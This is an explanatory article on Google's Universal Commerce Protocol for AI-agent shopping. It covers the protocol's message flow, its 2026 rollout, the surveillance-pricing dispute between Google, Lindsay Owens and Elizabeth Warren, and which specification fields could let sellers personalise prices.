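# Google's Universal Commerce Protocol: the dispute over prices and search visibility

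## How a purchase through Google's protocol works

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for the messages that AI agents and online shops exchange when someone buys something. An agent here is a program that carries out a task for a person, such as finding and ordering a suitcase. UCP covers product data, checkouts and orders. Google launched it with several retail companies on January 11, 2026, and has since used it to let people buy from shops within AI Mode, the conversational, AI-written part of Google Search, or within the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant.

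The launch set off two arguments. Critics said the protocol could let sellers charge people different prices based on their personal data, which Google denied. Search marketers said shops could lose the visits and visibility they depend on, and a member of Google's search staff disagreed with claims that search marketing was finished. Both arguments depend on who sends what to whom during a purchase, and on whose computer produces the price.

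### One standard in place of 2,500 connections

Without a common standard, a company that wants its assistant to sell goods has to build a connection to every shop, and every shop has to build one for every assistant. Handa and Gupta (2026), in *Under the Hood*, Google's technical introduction to UCP, call this an "N x N integration bottleneck". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, puts numbers to it: fifty assistants and fifty retailers need 50 × 50 = 2,500 separate connections. Under UCP each shop publishes one description of what its systems can do, and each assistant needs one piece of software that can read such descriptions. The same hundred companies then have a hundred pieces of work to do. (The comparison flatters the standard a little, since few shops would ever have wanted all fifty assistants.)

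In Rijo's chronology, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a rival standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, before Google released UCP. It came out on September 29, 2025, along with a checkout inside ChatGPT. Microsoft opened a checkout in its Copilot assistant on January 8, 2026, three days before UCP appeared.

Srinivasan (2026), Google's head of advertising and commerce, announced the protocol in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed in an agentic shopping era*. Google developed it with Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, and with the retailers and marketplaces Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. More than 20 other companies endorsed it, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, Best Buy and the Indian marketplace Flipkart. The post also introduced Direct Offers, a pilot for showing special discounts to selected shoppers in AI Mode.

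According to Rijo, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined UCP's governing Tech Council on April 24, filling ten of a possible sixteen seats. In slides from September, Handa (2026) counted more than 112 individual contributors since January and listed Booking.com, Hilton and Uber Eats among UCP's supporters.

UCP and Google's checkout are separate, though much of the commentary treats them as one. The standard is free for anyone to use, and UCP's *Core Concepts*, part of the official specification, allows any agent with a public profile to deal with any participating shop without registering first. A competitor's assistant could buy from a shop over UCP without Google's involvement. Google's checkout, the first working implementation, is much more selective. A seller needs an account with Google and must submit an interest form, then wait. In October, Rijo (2026) reported in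 *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* that Google still had to select American merchants before they could choose their checkout options.

### The parties to a sale

Four parties take part in a purchase: the shopper, the platform, the seller and the payment provider. The platform is the company whose agent or app the shopper uses. The seller, which the specification calls the "business", owns the goods and sets the price. The payment provider moves the money.

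The specification divides the roles slightly differently, treating the shopper as the "principal" on whose behalf the platform acts and splitting the payment side in two. The credential provider, typically a digital wallet, holds the shopper's card details and addresses. The payment service provider, a company such as Stripe or Adyen, charges the card for the seller. In Google's checkout, Google is both the platform, through AI Mode and Gemini, and the credential provider, through Google Wallet.

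The merchant remains the seller of record. UCP's *Glossary* calls this the "merchant of record" and defines it as the legal entity responsible for the sale, including financial liability and ownership of the order. If someone buys a Wayfair lamp inside Gemini, the seller is Wayfair. Google has said this in almost every announcement about the feature, and nothing in the specification contradicts it for ordinary retail sales.

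### A bouquet for 35 dollars

Handa and Gupta illustrate the exchange with a demonstration flower shop, which any programmer can run on a laptop. The demonstration uses the real message formats of the launch version.

A purchase begins with the shop's profile, a file that any agent can find at a fixed address on the shop's server, ending in "/.well-known/ucp". The flower shop's profile lists three functions: checkout, discounts and fulfillment (meaning delivery options). It also lists the payment methods the shop accepts, including Google Pay and Shopify's Shop Pay. The agent includes a link to its own profile with each request. The shop's server compares the two profiles and keeps the functions that both sides support. An agent that can handle a checkout but not discount codes can still buy from the shop without using the codes.

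Next the agent opens a checkout session, a kind of running order form on the shop's server. Its request contains:

- the item's identifier, "bouquet_roses", with the title "Red Rose"
- a quantity of one
- the buyer's name and email address
- the currency, US dollars, and the available payment methods

The agent's request doesn't include a price. The server returns a session number, a status of "ready_for_complete", and a price of 3500. Amounts in the launch specification, UCP (2026), are in cents, so the bouquet costs $35. The shop's records override what the agent sent, so the server also replaces the agent's title for the item, "Red Rose", with its own, "Bouquet of Red Roses".

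The agent then updates the session with a discount code, 10OFF. The shop's server again does the calculation and returns a subtotal of 3500, a discount of 350 and a new total of 3150, or $31.50. A field recording whether the discount was automatic is set to "false" because the agent requested it. A shop could also apply a discount that nobody requested.

The seller's server supplies the price, and the platform passes it on. This is fairly strong evidence against one crude version of the pricing fear, in which Google itself writes a price into the order. It doesn't show how the seller arrived at the price. The demonstration server uses a small database of sample products, but Handa and Gupta assure businesses that "you own your business logic", and a real shop can put any pricing method behind the same request. They also list "dynamic pricing" among the things that conversational shopping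 has to support. The phrase ordinarily means prices that change with demand, stock or time, not with the buyer's identity, though a seller's software could do both. In the demonstration, the server receives the buyer's name and email before it returns a price. The full protocol also has a context field for hints about the shopper and a procedure, identity linking, for connecting the shopper's account with the seller.

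The walkthrough stops before payment, but the specification describes the remaining steps. The seller lists the payment methods it accepts for that checkout. The platform gets a token from the shopper's wallet that stands in for the card details, so the platform doesn't have to handle them directly. The platform sends the token to the seller, which charges the card through its own payment service provider. The specification forbids the seller to send payment credentials back to the platform.

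In Google's version, the token comes from Google Pay, which uses the cards and shipping addresses saved in the shopper's Google Wallet. The seller does not need a Google Pay button on its website, but its payment company must be able to accept the token. The shopper sees only a few screens. Google's illustration of a Wayfair purchase shows a query, a product listing with a buy button, a page headed "Review your order" and a confirmation.

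A Google Merchant Center help page distinguishes UCP from two older ways to buy that look similar. The first is a checkout button on product listings, which takes the shopper to the seller's own site to complete the purchase. The second is Google's "agentic checkout", which Rijo dates to November 13, 2025. In that system, Google's software places the order on the seller's website at the customer's direction. With UCP, the agent exchanges data directly with the seller's systems, and the purchase happens on Google's own pages. Neither the shopper nor the software visits the seller's website, which worries search marketers.

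### Where Google gets its products

Before a shopper can buy the bouquet, Google has to show it to them. AI Mode answers long or many-sided questions that would once have taken several searches, and its written answers link to web pages. Budaraju's *Google Search*, the post that introduced AI Mode to Australia, gives the example of planning a day of café visits on foot in Melbourne and then asking a follow-up question about lunch. Gemini is a separate app for general conversation. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, a post from November 2025, announced that Gemini would show users in the United States product listings, comparison tables and prices from across the web.

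The listings depend heavily on the product feed, a structured file that sellers upload through Google's Merchant Center service. The feed has a line for each product and columns for its price, title and other attributes. To offer checkout on Google, a seller must have an active Merchant Center account and mark each eligible product with an attribute called "native_commerce". Listings without this attribute do not show the new buy button.

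A participating seller gives Google its prices twice. It sends them ahead of time in the feed, which supplies the listing the shopper sees while choosing. The seller's own server sends them again, live, when the shopper opens a checkout session, and that session provides the amount the shopper pays.

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of making pages or products appear prominently in unpaid search results. Its practitioners write page titles, organize sites and earn links from other sites, and they have usually measured success in visits. A sale that begins in an AI-written answer and ends in Google Pay produces no visit to the seller's site, so the SEO trade press has followed the rollout of UCP more closely than almost anyone else. Several of the dates below come from its coverage.

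### The rollout, January to December 2026

The January announcement said only that checkout would come "soon", and it reached shoppers a month later. On February 11, Srinivasan (2026) wrote in Google's letter *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026* that checkout was rolling out to Americans for goods from Etsy and Wayfair, with Shopify, Target and Walmart still to come. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026) confirmed the next day that search specialists were seeing it in AI Mode. Google's letter contradicts Rijo's explainer, which says Target and Walmart were selling through Gemini and AI Mode on the day of the January announcement.

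In March, *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* (Gupta, 2026) announced a simpler way for sellers to join on Google and new optional functions for the standard, including a cart.

According to Rijo, Google extended checkout from AI Mode to its standard search results in May. Until then, people had to open a conversational tool to see the buy button. On May 20, Google's *How we're helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) set out plans for the rest of the year: a Universal Cart that holds items from several retailers, checkout in Canada and Australia "in the coming months" and later in the United Kingdom, and extensions to hotel booking and food delivery.

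*The Iconic, Kogan test Google's agentic AI checkout* (Kelly, 2026) reported on June 19 that Australians could make single-item purchases in Search, AI Mode and Gemini. The Iconic, Kogan, Adore Beauty, Bunnings and Petbarn were the first shops to try it. Google was testing purchases from Flipkart in India by late September, according to *Google (NASDAQ: GOOGL) Pilots Direct Flipkart Purchases* (Scott, 2026).

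Universal Cart opened to American shoppers in Search and the Gemini app on October 15, the date given in *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026) on Google's blog. *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search* (Schwartz, 2026) listed Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair and many Shopify merchants as participants. Walmart and Target had helped to write the standard.

Canada followed on November 4. Toneguzzi (2026), in *Google expands AI-powered shopping and direct checkout to Canadian consumers*, named the first sellers as lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, the department store Simons and selected Shopify merchants. Quintet (2026), in *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada*, reported that Google plans to offer a simplified set-up through Merchant Center from 2027 that would let more retailers turn on checkout from their own accounts.

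Schwartz (2026) reported on December 1, in *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India*, that Google had rewritten its help page for shoppers. A copy archived on October 6 limited checkout in AI Mode to eligible American retailers, while the new text names retailers in the United States, Australia and India. Australians had been able to buy this way since June, so the date of the change doesn't reliably show when the feature launched. Another line restricts the feature in the United States to signed-in adults and extends it to "eligible merchants in India, Canada, Australia, and the UK", in English. About six months earlier, Google had said that Britain would come later than the others.

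## The pricing accusation and Google's answer

The argument over prices began on January 11, the day Google announced UCP. Lindsay Owens, executive director of the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group in Washington, wrote on X that Google's plan included "personalized upselling". She described this as "Analyzing your chat data and using it to overcharge you." Owens calls this surveillance pricing, by which she means charging people different prices for the same item based on their personal data. The more neutral name is personalized pricing.

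Owens had worked on the subject before. Groundwork and Consumer Reports had investigated price tests at Instacart, a grocery delivery company. *Big Tech's AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for 'Surveillance Pricing' Laws* (Swant, 2026) reported that their findings prompted New York's attorney general to demand details from Instacart the same month.

Owens's first post drew 456,200 views, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade site, and she kept posting through January 12. She wrote that Google was building "an NSA for capitalism", a reference to the American electronic spying agency, and that UCP "could create the ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze" by merging search history, AI conversations and retailers' data. Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, reposted the thread. Search Engine Journal's *Google* quotes Warren as adding that Google was helping retailers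 "trick you into spending more money".

Google replied through its News from Google account on X that "these claims around pricing are inaccurate." It said it would "strictly prohibit merchants from showing prices on Google that are higher" than those on their own sites. Google also addressed upselling and Direct Offers, the discount pilot.

PPC Land dates this reply January 13, while a later letter from Warren dates it January 12. Every post on X has a number that encodes when it was posted, and the number in Warren's footnote corresponds to 23:14 UTC on January 12. At that time it was still January 12 in the United States but already January 13 in much of Europe. Google replied about 31 hours after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the protocol on X.

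### Owens's claims and Google's replies

Upselling means showing a shopper a more expensive product than the one they first considered. Owens's phrase condenses a line in the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Roadmap*, a list of features planned for later versions. The line describes modules that would let businesses offer "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context". The roadmap doesn't define "user context", and Owens added the parts about chats and prices, which don't appear in the line. Her guess about chats is reasonable, since a conversation with Gemini is an obvious place to learn what a shopper wants. Her step from upselling to overcharging is much weaker, because showing someone a $300 suitcase beside the $200 one they asked about doesn't raise the price of either.

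Google made roughly this point. It wrote that upselling "is not about overcharging" but is a standard way for retailers to show premium options, and that the choice remains with the user. Megan Gray, a former attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, agreed. She told Swant that she was the last person to give Google the benefit of the doubt, but that "upselling is not the same thing as surveillance pricing." However, Google didn't explain what "personalized" meant or which facts about a shopper would determine who sees the $300 suitcase.

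Owens also objected to special prices for members. Storyboard18, an Indian business news site summarizing a TechCrunch report, wrote that she had pointed to the new-member discounts and loyalty offers Pichai described at a retail conference. The roadmap also lists loyalty and member benefits, which shoppers would get by linking their accounts. Google didn't discuss member prices specifically. Its closest answer was that sellers can use Direct Offers to lower a price or add something like free shipping, but that it "cannot be used to raise prices". A discount for some shoppers still means that two people can pay different amounts for the same thing, even if neither pays more than the listed price.

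Her broadest claim was about data. She wrote that Google and big retailers would "swap data & train their algorithm into a price gouging behemoth", and named Lowe's, Michaels and Reebok as companies already in the pilot. Shopifreaks' *Google denies that it will use Universal Commerce Protocol for "surveillance pricing"* (2026) condensed a longer thread of hers into six steps. In this account, Google would:

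- build a profile from the shopper's purchase history with retailers
- get permission to share data through one general consent button
- put consent to the sale of data into the checkout itself
- use the data to personalize offers and price increases
- make shoppers less sensitive to price through Direct Offers
- steer them toward Google-powered chatbots that collect more data

Some of these steps have a basis in Google's published plans, particularly account linking and discounts for selected shoppers. The price increases are Owens's prediction.

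Google's posts on X did not address data pooling. Google came closest to addressing it in a separate statement to TechCrunch, which Storyboard18 also reported. A spokesperson said that Business Agent, a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions on a retailer's behalf, cannot change a retailer's prices based on individual data. This assurance is narrow because it does not cover retailers' own pricing software.

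Owens's last complaint was about an instruction to developers in UCP's documentation that "the scope complexity should be hidden in the consent screen". Google said this meant grouping permissions into one, so that a shopper wouldn't have to approve creating, updating and cancelling an order separately.

### Present features and planned ones

Part of the disagreement arose because Owens was reading a roadmap, while Google was replying about products it had launched or was about to launch. Steven Liss, who said he had run millions of ads in AI search, told Owens on X that upselling suited shoppers better than showing an ad for a direct competitor, which would contradict the AI's recommendation. Owens replied that "the proposed eventual capabilities expand beyond what you are describing".

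Owens's accusation and Google's answer each have a weakness. In January, Owens presented the upsell modules as part of "the plan", with companies "already signed on". But the roadmap carries a note that it isn't a commitment to deliver any feature, and a version from May 2026 still listed the modules as upcoming. Google had published the roadmap to show partners where the standard was going, so critics had good reason to examine it. Google's statement about what Direct Offers can do today doesn't settle what a future module might do.

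Google also answered a simpler accusation than the one Owens had made. Its rule prohibits merchants from showing a higher price on Google than on their own websites. Owens was worried about one shopper paying more than another, which could happen in both places at once. Some of the trade press repeated Google's version of the accusation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) described critics as believing that AI Mode would show a higher price than the retailer's own site, and called the idea "crazy" because Google already checks for this. Search Engine Journal's headline stated that checkout in AI Mode "Can't Raise Prices", although Google had said only that it prohibits merchants from showing higher prices. PPC Land observed that these are platform rules, which don't make a different arrangement technically impossible.

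Google went further in its statement to Swant, published on January 22. A spokesperson said that claims about AI tools enabling algorithmic pricing were inaccurate, and that the standard was meant only to keep prices in AI search and chat in line with retailers' own listings. That description leaves out the standard's handling of orders and payments, and it is hard to reconcile with the mention of "dynamic pricing" in Google's own technical introduction. The spokesperson added that Direct Offers gives discounts "rather than different prices", in Swant's paraphrase, though a shopper who doesn't receive the discount may not see the distinction. Swant noted that Google still hadn't explained what data determines who gets an offer, or how a shopper would find out.

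### Warren's letter

Warren raised the subject again on February 3 in a three-page letter to Pichai that described three ways Google's retail partnerships might hurt shoppers (Warren, 2026).

The first was that Google could manipulate vulnerable users, using health or financial information they had shared in Search or Gemini to persuade them to spend more or to choose a partner's product over a competitor's. This version of the upselling complaint is stronger than the one on X because a worried person can overspend even if no one changes the price.

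Warren also feared personalized pricing itself. She wrote that AI agents could use a person's shopping, search and chat history to set the price at "the highest amount a user is likely to pay". She named both Google and its retail partners as possibly responsible for this, which fits the protocol better than accusing Google alone.

Warren also raised the risk of tacit collusion, in which competing sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so. She thought UCP might encourage this by letting retailers' AI agents communicate while each pursued profit. In the purchases Google has described, however, the shopper's agent exchanges messages with a retailer, and retailers send none to each other. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for stricter antitrust enforcement, had raised a related concern with Swant in January. He was more worried about Google's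 position between shoppers and sellers, where it could control the buying interface, sellers' access to it and the advertising.

The letter ended with twelve questions, several of them in parts. The main ones were:

- What data will Google give retailers, what will they give Google, and how will each obtain consent?
- Will Google combine Gemini chats with data from retailers and from Search, Gmail and Maps?
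- Will "user context" include location, health or financial data, or private messages?
- Will Google or its partners show different people different prices as part of UCP, and if not, how will Google make sure that retailers don't?
- Will Gemini tell users when it suggests something because of an upselling goal or advertising, and can they opt out?
- Does Google require retailers by contract to charge the same prices on their own sites as on Google?
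- How will Google rank its partners' products against everyone else's?

Warren asked for answers by February 17. Her most useful question was about different prices for different people, because it asked for a yes or no that Google's posts had not given. The question also covered the retailers.

The letter seriously misstates what Google said. After describing how Google might exploit health and financial data, Warren wrote that "Google has admitted that it will use such sensitive data" to help retailers sell more "premium" products. Her footnote cites the News from Google post of January 12. In that post, Google wrote about showing shoppers "additional premium product options" but did not mention health, financial or any other personal data. Warren also asked Google whether "user context" would include sensitive data, which she would not have needed to ask if Google had already admitted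 it.

The next day, a press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren Sounds the Alarm on Google's New AI Shopping Partnerships* (2026), repeated the supposed admission more flatly. It also accused Google of planning to hide shoppers' ability to choose which data they share. The documentation refers to hiding the "complexity" of permissions, which is also open to objection but isn't the same as hiding a choice.

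### After the deadline

Warren posted again on February 9, writing "I'm pushing for answers." *Elizabeth Warren 'Pushing For Answers'* (Gairola, 2026) reported that Google did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Google's checkout opened two days after her post, six days before Warren's deadline.

Neither Google nor Warren's office appears to have published a reply to the letter, though Google may have answered privately. Google's public position is still the one in its January statements, which came before the letter and leave most of its twelve questions unanswered.

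Owens returned to Google's main defense on August 4, when she testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Your Data, Their Profit*, Owens (2026) argued that Google's rule "is not a protection consumers can rely on", because Google made it and retailers are the ones who pay Google. This was a better reply than her January posts because she only had to show that Google could change the rule or enforce it badly, and that shoppers would have little way of knowing. She no longer had to show that Google was lying about the rule.

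Her example was less convincing. She asked the senators to imagine a parent who consults Gemini about a child's fever and then asks it to order a thermometer and medicine. Gemini could recognize the urgency, she wrote, and "charge the parent more than other customers". But Gemini doesn't set the price, so the seller would have to learn about the fever, or guess at the urgency, and then raise the price. In the opening statement she prepared for the same hearing, Owens used Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant, instead of Gemini. That version requires fewer assumptions, because the company that learns about the fever also sets the price, but it doesn't depend on UCP.

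Walmart has since promised to "price the product, not the person", as *Walmart rules out personalised pricing, including by its AI assistant* (Dina, 2026) reported on September 28. For one of UCP's largest sellers, this comes closer to answering Warren's question about different prices than anything Google has published. It is still a company's promise about its own conduct, and it doesn't bind the other retailers that sell through Google.

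Owens wants legislation instead. In her testimony she supported a federal bill to stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices, and pointed to a New Jersey law, signed in July, that bans the practice for groceries and other household essentials. She also backed a proposal by Senator Mark Warner. By her description, it would hold an AI agent spending someone's money to the standard of a human broker or attorney, who must act in the client's interest and disclose conflicts. New York has required companies since November 2025 to disclose when they use personal data to set prices, but it is unclear whether this covers tools like Google's. When Swant asked, the law's sponsor gave no answer and the attorney general's office declined to be specific.

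Potts (2026), in *Surveillance Pricers, Elizabeth Warren Is Coming for You*, reported on November 14 that Senator Warren, who is due to chair the Senate Banking Committee, had singled out surveillance pricing as a target. As chair, she could call hearings and question witnesses in public, which may give her a better way of getting a response.

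## What shopper data can reach the seller who sets the price

A seller can tailor a price to a shopper only if it knows something about that shopper when it calculates the price. Under UCP, the seller's server calculates the price, so the pricing accusation depends on what a platform such as Google sends to that server beforehand. The specification defines each field of this data, and its developers have changed the fields during the year. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* counted the August release as the fourth. The four versions are dated January 11, January 23, April 8 and August 25.

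The specification puts some verbs in capitals because they have fixed meanings. MUST means something is required, SHOULD means it is recommended but a company can depart from it for good reason, and MAY means it is allowed.

### The order form, version by version

UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) lists the fields in the January 11 launch version. Each checkout has an optional "buyer" field for a name, an email address and a phone number, and a delivery extension adds the shipping address. There is no field for context, signals or attribution. When Owens wrote about chat data on January 11 and 12, the protocol had no field designed to carry chat data.

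Personalized pricing was still possible. A seller that receives an email address with the first request can look up what that customer has bought, how often they return things and whether they usually wait for a sale, then choose a price based on that history. The launch version does not suggest or prevent this. Of the fields added since, only a linked account identifies a shopper as well as an email address does.

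The UCP version dated January 23, eleven days after Google's reply to Owens, added the context field. The *Schema Reference* for that version describes it as provisional information about the buyer for "relevance and localization", and lists pricing among its uses, along with availability, currency, tax, shipping and "student or affiliation discounts". The field could hold only a country, a region and a postal code. Most of these uses are ordinary, since a shop can't estimate sales tax or delivery without knowing roughly where the goods are going. But a ZIP code also roughly indicates income, and the reference lists pricing separately from tax and shipping.

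The April 8 version went much further. UCP's *Schema Reference* for April adds four kinds of context: language, currency, intent and eligibility.

Intent is free text about what the shopper wants. The two examples are "looking for a gift under $50" and "need something durable for outdoor use". The description lists its purposes as "relevance, recommendations, and personalization" and doesn't mention prices, but the first example reveals the shopper's budget. A seller with a $35 gift would learn that this customer might pay up to $15 more.

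The fever example that Owens gave the Senate leaves out how the seller would learn of the fever, and the intent field offers one way. Gemini could put the fever, or just the urgency, into this field, though the seller would still have to choose to raise the price.

Eligibility is a list of benefits the shopper claims, such as a gold loyalty membership or student status. Claims the seller recognizes MAY influence its response, with examples including "adjusted pricing in catalog" and "provisional discounts at cart or checkout". This explicitly allows information about a shopper to change the price. The obvious use is a lower price for members or students, though "adjusted" could also mean a higher one. The seller has to check the claim at checkout against "binding transaction data", so a shopper who turns out not to qualify can lose a student price shown in the catalog.

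The April version also introduced a privacy recommendation that context as a whole "SHOULD be non-identifying", while eligibility claims MUST be. A seller can still charge more to people in a hurry, or in an expensive ZIP code, without knowing who they are. The same request can also include the buyer field, which has a name and email address.

Signals and attribution also date from April. The protocol describes signals as "Environment data provided by the platform to support authorization and abuse prevention", which in practice includes details such as the shopper's internet address. The platform must have observed the data or obtained it from a source that others can check. Attribution holds campaign and click identifiers like those that advertisers add to web links, mainly so that sellers can measure which ads work. An advertiser that aimed a campaign at a particular audience would also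 learn that the shopper probably belonged to that audience. Neither description prohibits sellers from using the data to set prices.

The current version of UCP's *Schema Reference*, which postdates the August 25 release, adds the identifier of a saved home store and a ranking of preferred payment methods. The home store is clearly useful for groceries, where stock varies between branches. The current version also describes a function called "ask", which lets a platform send a seller a free-form question for the shopper. The wording on eligibility is the same as in April.

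### Linking a shopper's account

A linked account tells the seller exactly who is asking. UCP uses OAuth 2.0, a widely used method for letting one service act through a person's account with another. UCP's *Identity Linking Capability*, in the April version, sets out the exchange:

1. The platform fetches a file from the seller's server that contains the sign-in address and the permissions, or "scopes", that the seller recognizes.
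2. The platform sends the shopper to the seller's sign-in page with a list of the scopes it wants.
3. The shopper signs in there and agrees, and the seller returns a temporary code to the platform.
4. The platform exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters tied to the shopper's account.
5. The platform attaches the token to its later requests, and the seller's server recognizes the customer.

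The consent screen appears in the third step. Owens quoted part of an instruction about it, and the launch version of UCP's *Identity Linking Capability* contains the full text. It reads "The scope complexity should be hidden in the consent screen shown to the user", and adds that "they shouldn't see one row for each action, but rather a general one", such as "Allow [platform] to manage checkout sessions".

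The full sentence supports Google's explanation that it was about grouping permissions. The launch text lists six actions on a checkout session: get, create, update, delete, cancel and complete. A shopper would have learned very little more from six separate rows than from one.

A line just above it is harder to defend, and Google's explanation didn't cover it. Under that line, platforms would ask users to authorize every scope that UCP might need, even those a particular shop didn't support. The launch text defined only one scope, for checkout sessions, so the line had little effect at first. But as developers added scopes for order histories or loyalty points, shoppers would have agreed in advance to scopes that a particular shop didn't support.

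The April version reversed this. A platform must now request "only the derived scope set", which it gets by taking the seller's list, removing scopes for functions it doesn't support, and keeping the ones it intends to use. Consent screens still group permissions, but the text recommends grouping them "intelligibly", as in "Allow [platform] to view your order history".

The April 8 date on this version is a little misleading. amithanda (2026), in *feat!: identity linking OAuth 2.0 foundation with capability-driven scopes*, proposed the rewrite on April 12 on GitHub, where developers maintain the standard, and a later set of fixes prepared it for inclusion in the April 8 version. The proposal gives technical reasons for the rewrite and doesn't present it as a response to Owens or Warren. An earlier attempt had accidentally made guest checkout depend on a linked account, and the developers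 had to withdraw it.

The same rewrite contains a passage that supports the critics better than the consent sentence does. It describes three levels of access: anyone can browse a public catalog, a platform with its own credentials can place a guest order, and a platform with a shopper's token can get "Saved addresses, full order history, personalized pricing". The launch text had mentioned "personalized offers" but not personalized pricing, so the mention of pricing entered the specification at least three months after Google called the claims about pricing inaccurate.

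The April text doesn't define "personalized pricing" or limit it to discounts. The term could simply mean the prices that shops have long shown members and trade customers after they sign in. The text also uses the terms "member pricing" and "loyalty pricing", and it includes a prompt that a seller could show guests: "Sign in for member pricing and personalized results." One of its examples is a wholesaler whose customers see different prices depending on their accounts.

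Scopes limit what the platform can do at the shop, but the seller can use the linked account to decide on member prices "regardless of which scopes were granted". A shopper who lets Google read only past orders has still told the seller who they are. Much of the argument about the consent screen left out this identification, which is the part of linking that matters most for prices.

The August 25 version of UCP's *Identity Linking Capability* keeps "personalized pricing" and makes linking quicker. If a seller trusts an outside identity provider that the shopper has already connected to the platform, the platform can get a signed statement of identity from the provider and exchange it for the seller's token. The shopper doesn't have to go through another sign-in page for each shop. The text recommends that the platform first offer a choice of providers and show whose identity information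 the seller will receive.

Since August, the protocol has also allowed the seller to return a shopper's loyalty membership, saved payment methods and profile details to the platform when a request carries the shopper's token. This partly supports Owens's claim that Google and retailers would "swap data", although the text requires the shopper's authorization and recommends sending only what the transaction needs. The protocol doesn't provide for the pooled training of pricing software that she predicted.

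### The buyer consent extension

An optional extension lets a platform report what a shopper has agreed to. At launch it had four yes-or-no fields, for analytics, stored preferences, marketing and the sale of data to third parties. The field for data sales refers to the California Consumer Privacy Act. UCP's *Buyer consent* page for April lists the same four fields.

Owens had said that Google would put consent to the sale of data into the checkout, and the standard had a field for it from the start. Her summary left out that the field can record a refusal as well as an agreement.

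UCP's *Buyer Consent Extension* for August 25 records who made each consent choice. Every purpose now has a "granted" value and a source, which is "business" when the value is the seller's default and "platform" when the shopper has stated a preference. In one example, the seller's defaults allow analytics and let the shop "Remember preferences and personalize the shopping experience". The platform decides which choices to show the shopper and when, so someone could complete a purchase under those defaults without having seen them. The record would at least show that the seller set them. The platform also can't present a choice made at one shop to another as the shopper's decision.

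The extension does little about prices. None of its four standard purposes covers setting them, although a seller can define others. Once a shopper's choice is recorded, the extension "does not dictate either party's behavior", which it leaves to company policy and the law. Refusing marketing emails doesn't tell the seller to ignore a shopper's purchase history when pricing a coat, and the protocol gives the shopper no standard way to request that.

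### Two shoppers and one pair of shoes

Suppose Ana and Ben ask for the same running shoes in the same minute, from the same ZIP code, through a platform that uses the April version. The seller's product feed lists the shoes at $100. The platform describes Ana's intent as "needs shoes for a race on Saturday" and Ben's as "comparing prices, in no hurry". The seller decides to charge Ben $85 to avoid losing the sale. It can return that price in two ways.

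| What the seller returns | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **With a discount entry** | | |
| Unit price | $100 | $100 |
| Discount | none | $15, "Weekend offer" |
| Total before tax and shipping | $100 | $85 |
| **With a different unit price** | | |
| Unit price | $100 | $85 |
| Discount | none | none |
| Total before tax and shipping | $100 | $85 |

A discount entry lets Ben's platform show him that he got $15 off. It has a title, an amount and an optional "automatic" value, which means only that the seller's rules applied the discount without a code. A sale open to everyone would produce the same entry. Ana's response contains no discount and no sign that anyone else received one.

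The different unit price is even harder to notice. An item in a checkout has an identifier, a title, a price and perhaps a picture, but no field for a reference price or the reason behind the price. Nothing connects the $85 to what Ben's platform wrote about him. If the product page also shows $100, Ben may notice that he is paying less, but he can't tell whether the reason is his request, a sale that began a minute ago, or an outdated feed.

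If the seller instead charged Ana $115, Google could compare that with the $100 in the feed, and its rule against higher prices would apply. When Ana pays the listed price and Ben pays less, Google would find no overcharge this way, although the gap between their prices is nearly the same.

A seller could use the protocol to disclose that it had set a price for an individual shopper. Since launch, a seller's response has been able to include a warning that the platform is required to display. The examples cover final sales, age limits and the notices about hazardous chemicals that California requires under Proposition 65. They don't include a notice of the kind New York requires, that a company used personal data to set the price, but one would fit the same format.

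### What Google's own checkout sends

Google sends the seller much less data before the first price than the protocol allows. According to *Native checkout REST API implementation*, Google's guide to the April version for sellers' developers, Google sends the items, their quantities and a partial address (city, state, ZIP code and country) when a shopper clicks "Buy now". In the guide's example, the context field contains only the language, English. The example includes no name, email address, intent, eligibility claim or click identifier.

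In the guide's example, the seller then returns prices of $100 for running shoes and $25 for a T-shirt. With $5.49 in fees, $5 for shipping and an estimated $10.50 in tax, the total is $145.99. If the shopper picks an address in another city, the seller recalculates shipping and tax, and the total becomes $147.69, but the price of the shoes stays the same.

Google sends the shopper's name, email address, phone number and full street address only when the shopper clicks "Pay with GPay". In the flower-shop demonstration, by contrast, the shop received a name and email address before returning any price. Google's *原生结账 REST API 实现*, the Chinese edition of the guide for the January 23 version, also says these details are sent at the click, so Google didn't introduce the delay in April.

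After receiving the shopper's details, the seller returns the whole checkout again, including the price of each item. Under the guide, the seller should recalculate taxes and shipping "as necessary", and item prices stay the same in the example. The seller could technically change an item's price at this point, but Google would then have both the old and new prices for the same session.

Google's *Risk signals* lists the data that sellers can use to detect fraud. It includes:

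- the shopper's internet address, country and state
- the type of device and its time zone
- the browser, its language and the size of its window
- the results of checks on the card and billing address

Google shares these "primarily" when it completes the purchase, after the seller has given its price. According to the page, the email address is the one on the shopper's Google account. If the shopper also uses that address at the shop, the seller can match the order to an existing customer. The checkout guide's example also contains a long buyer identifier, which the list of signals doesn't explain.

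In an earlier edition of *Risk signals*, Google said it might later support "an even richer data exchange with merchants". The current edition has a separate category for location, which the earlier one lacked.

The best evidence for Google's side is how little the seller first learns about a guest. Google's first request gives the seller a rough location and a list of goods. A shop's own website can usually see a visitor's internet address and browser from the first page, and can recognize a returning customer from a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. The guide describes no way to pass a shopper's conversation with Gemini to the seller.

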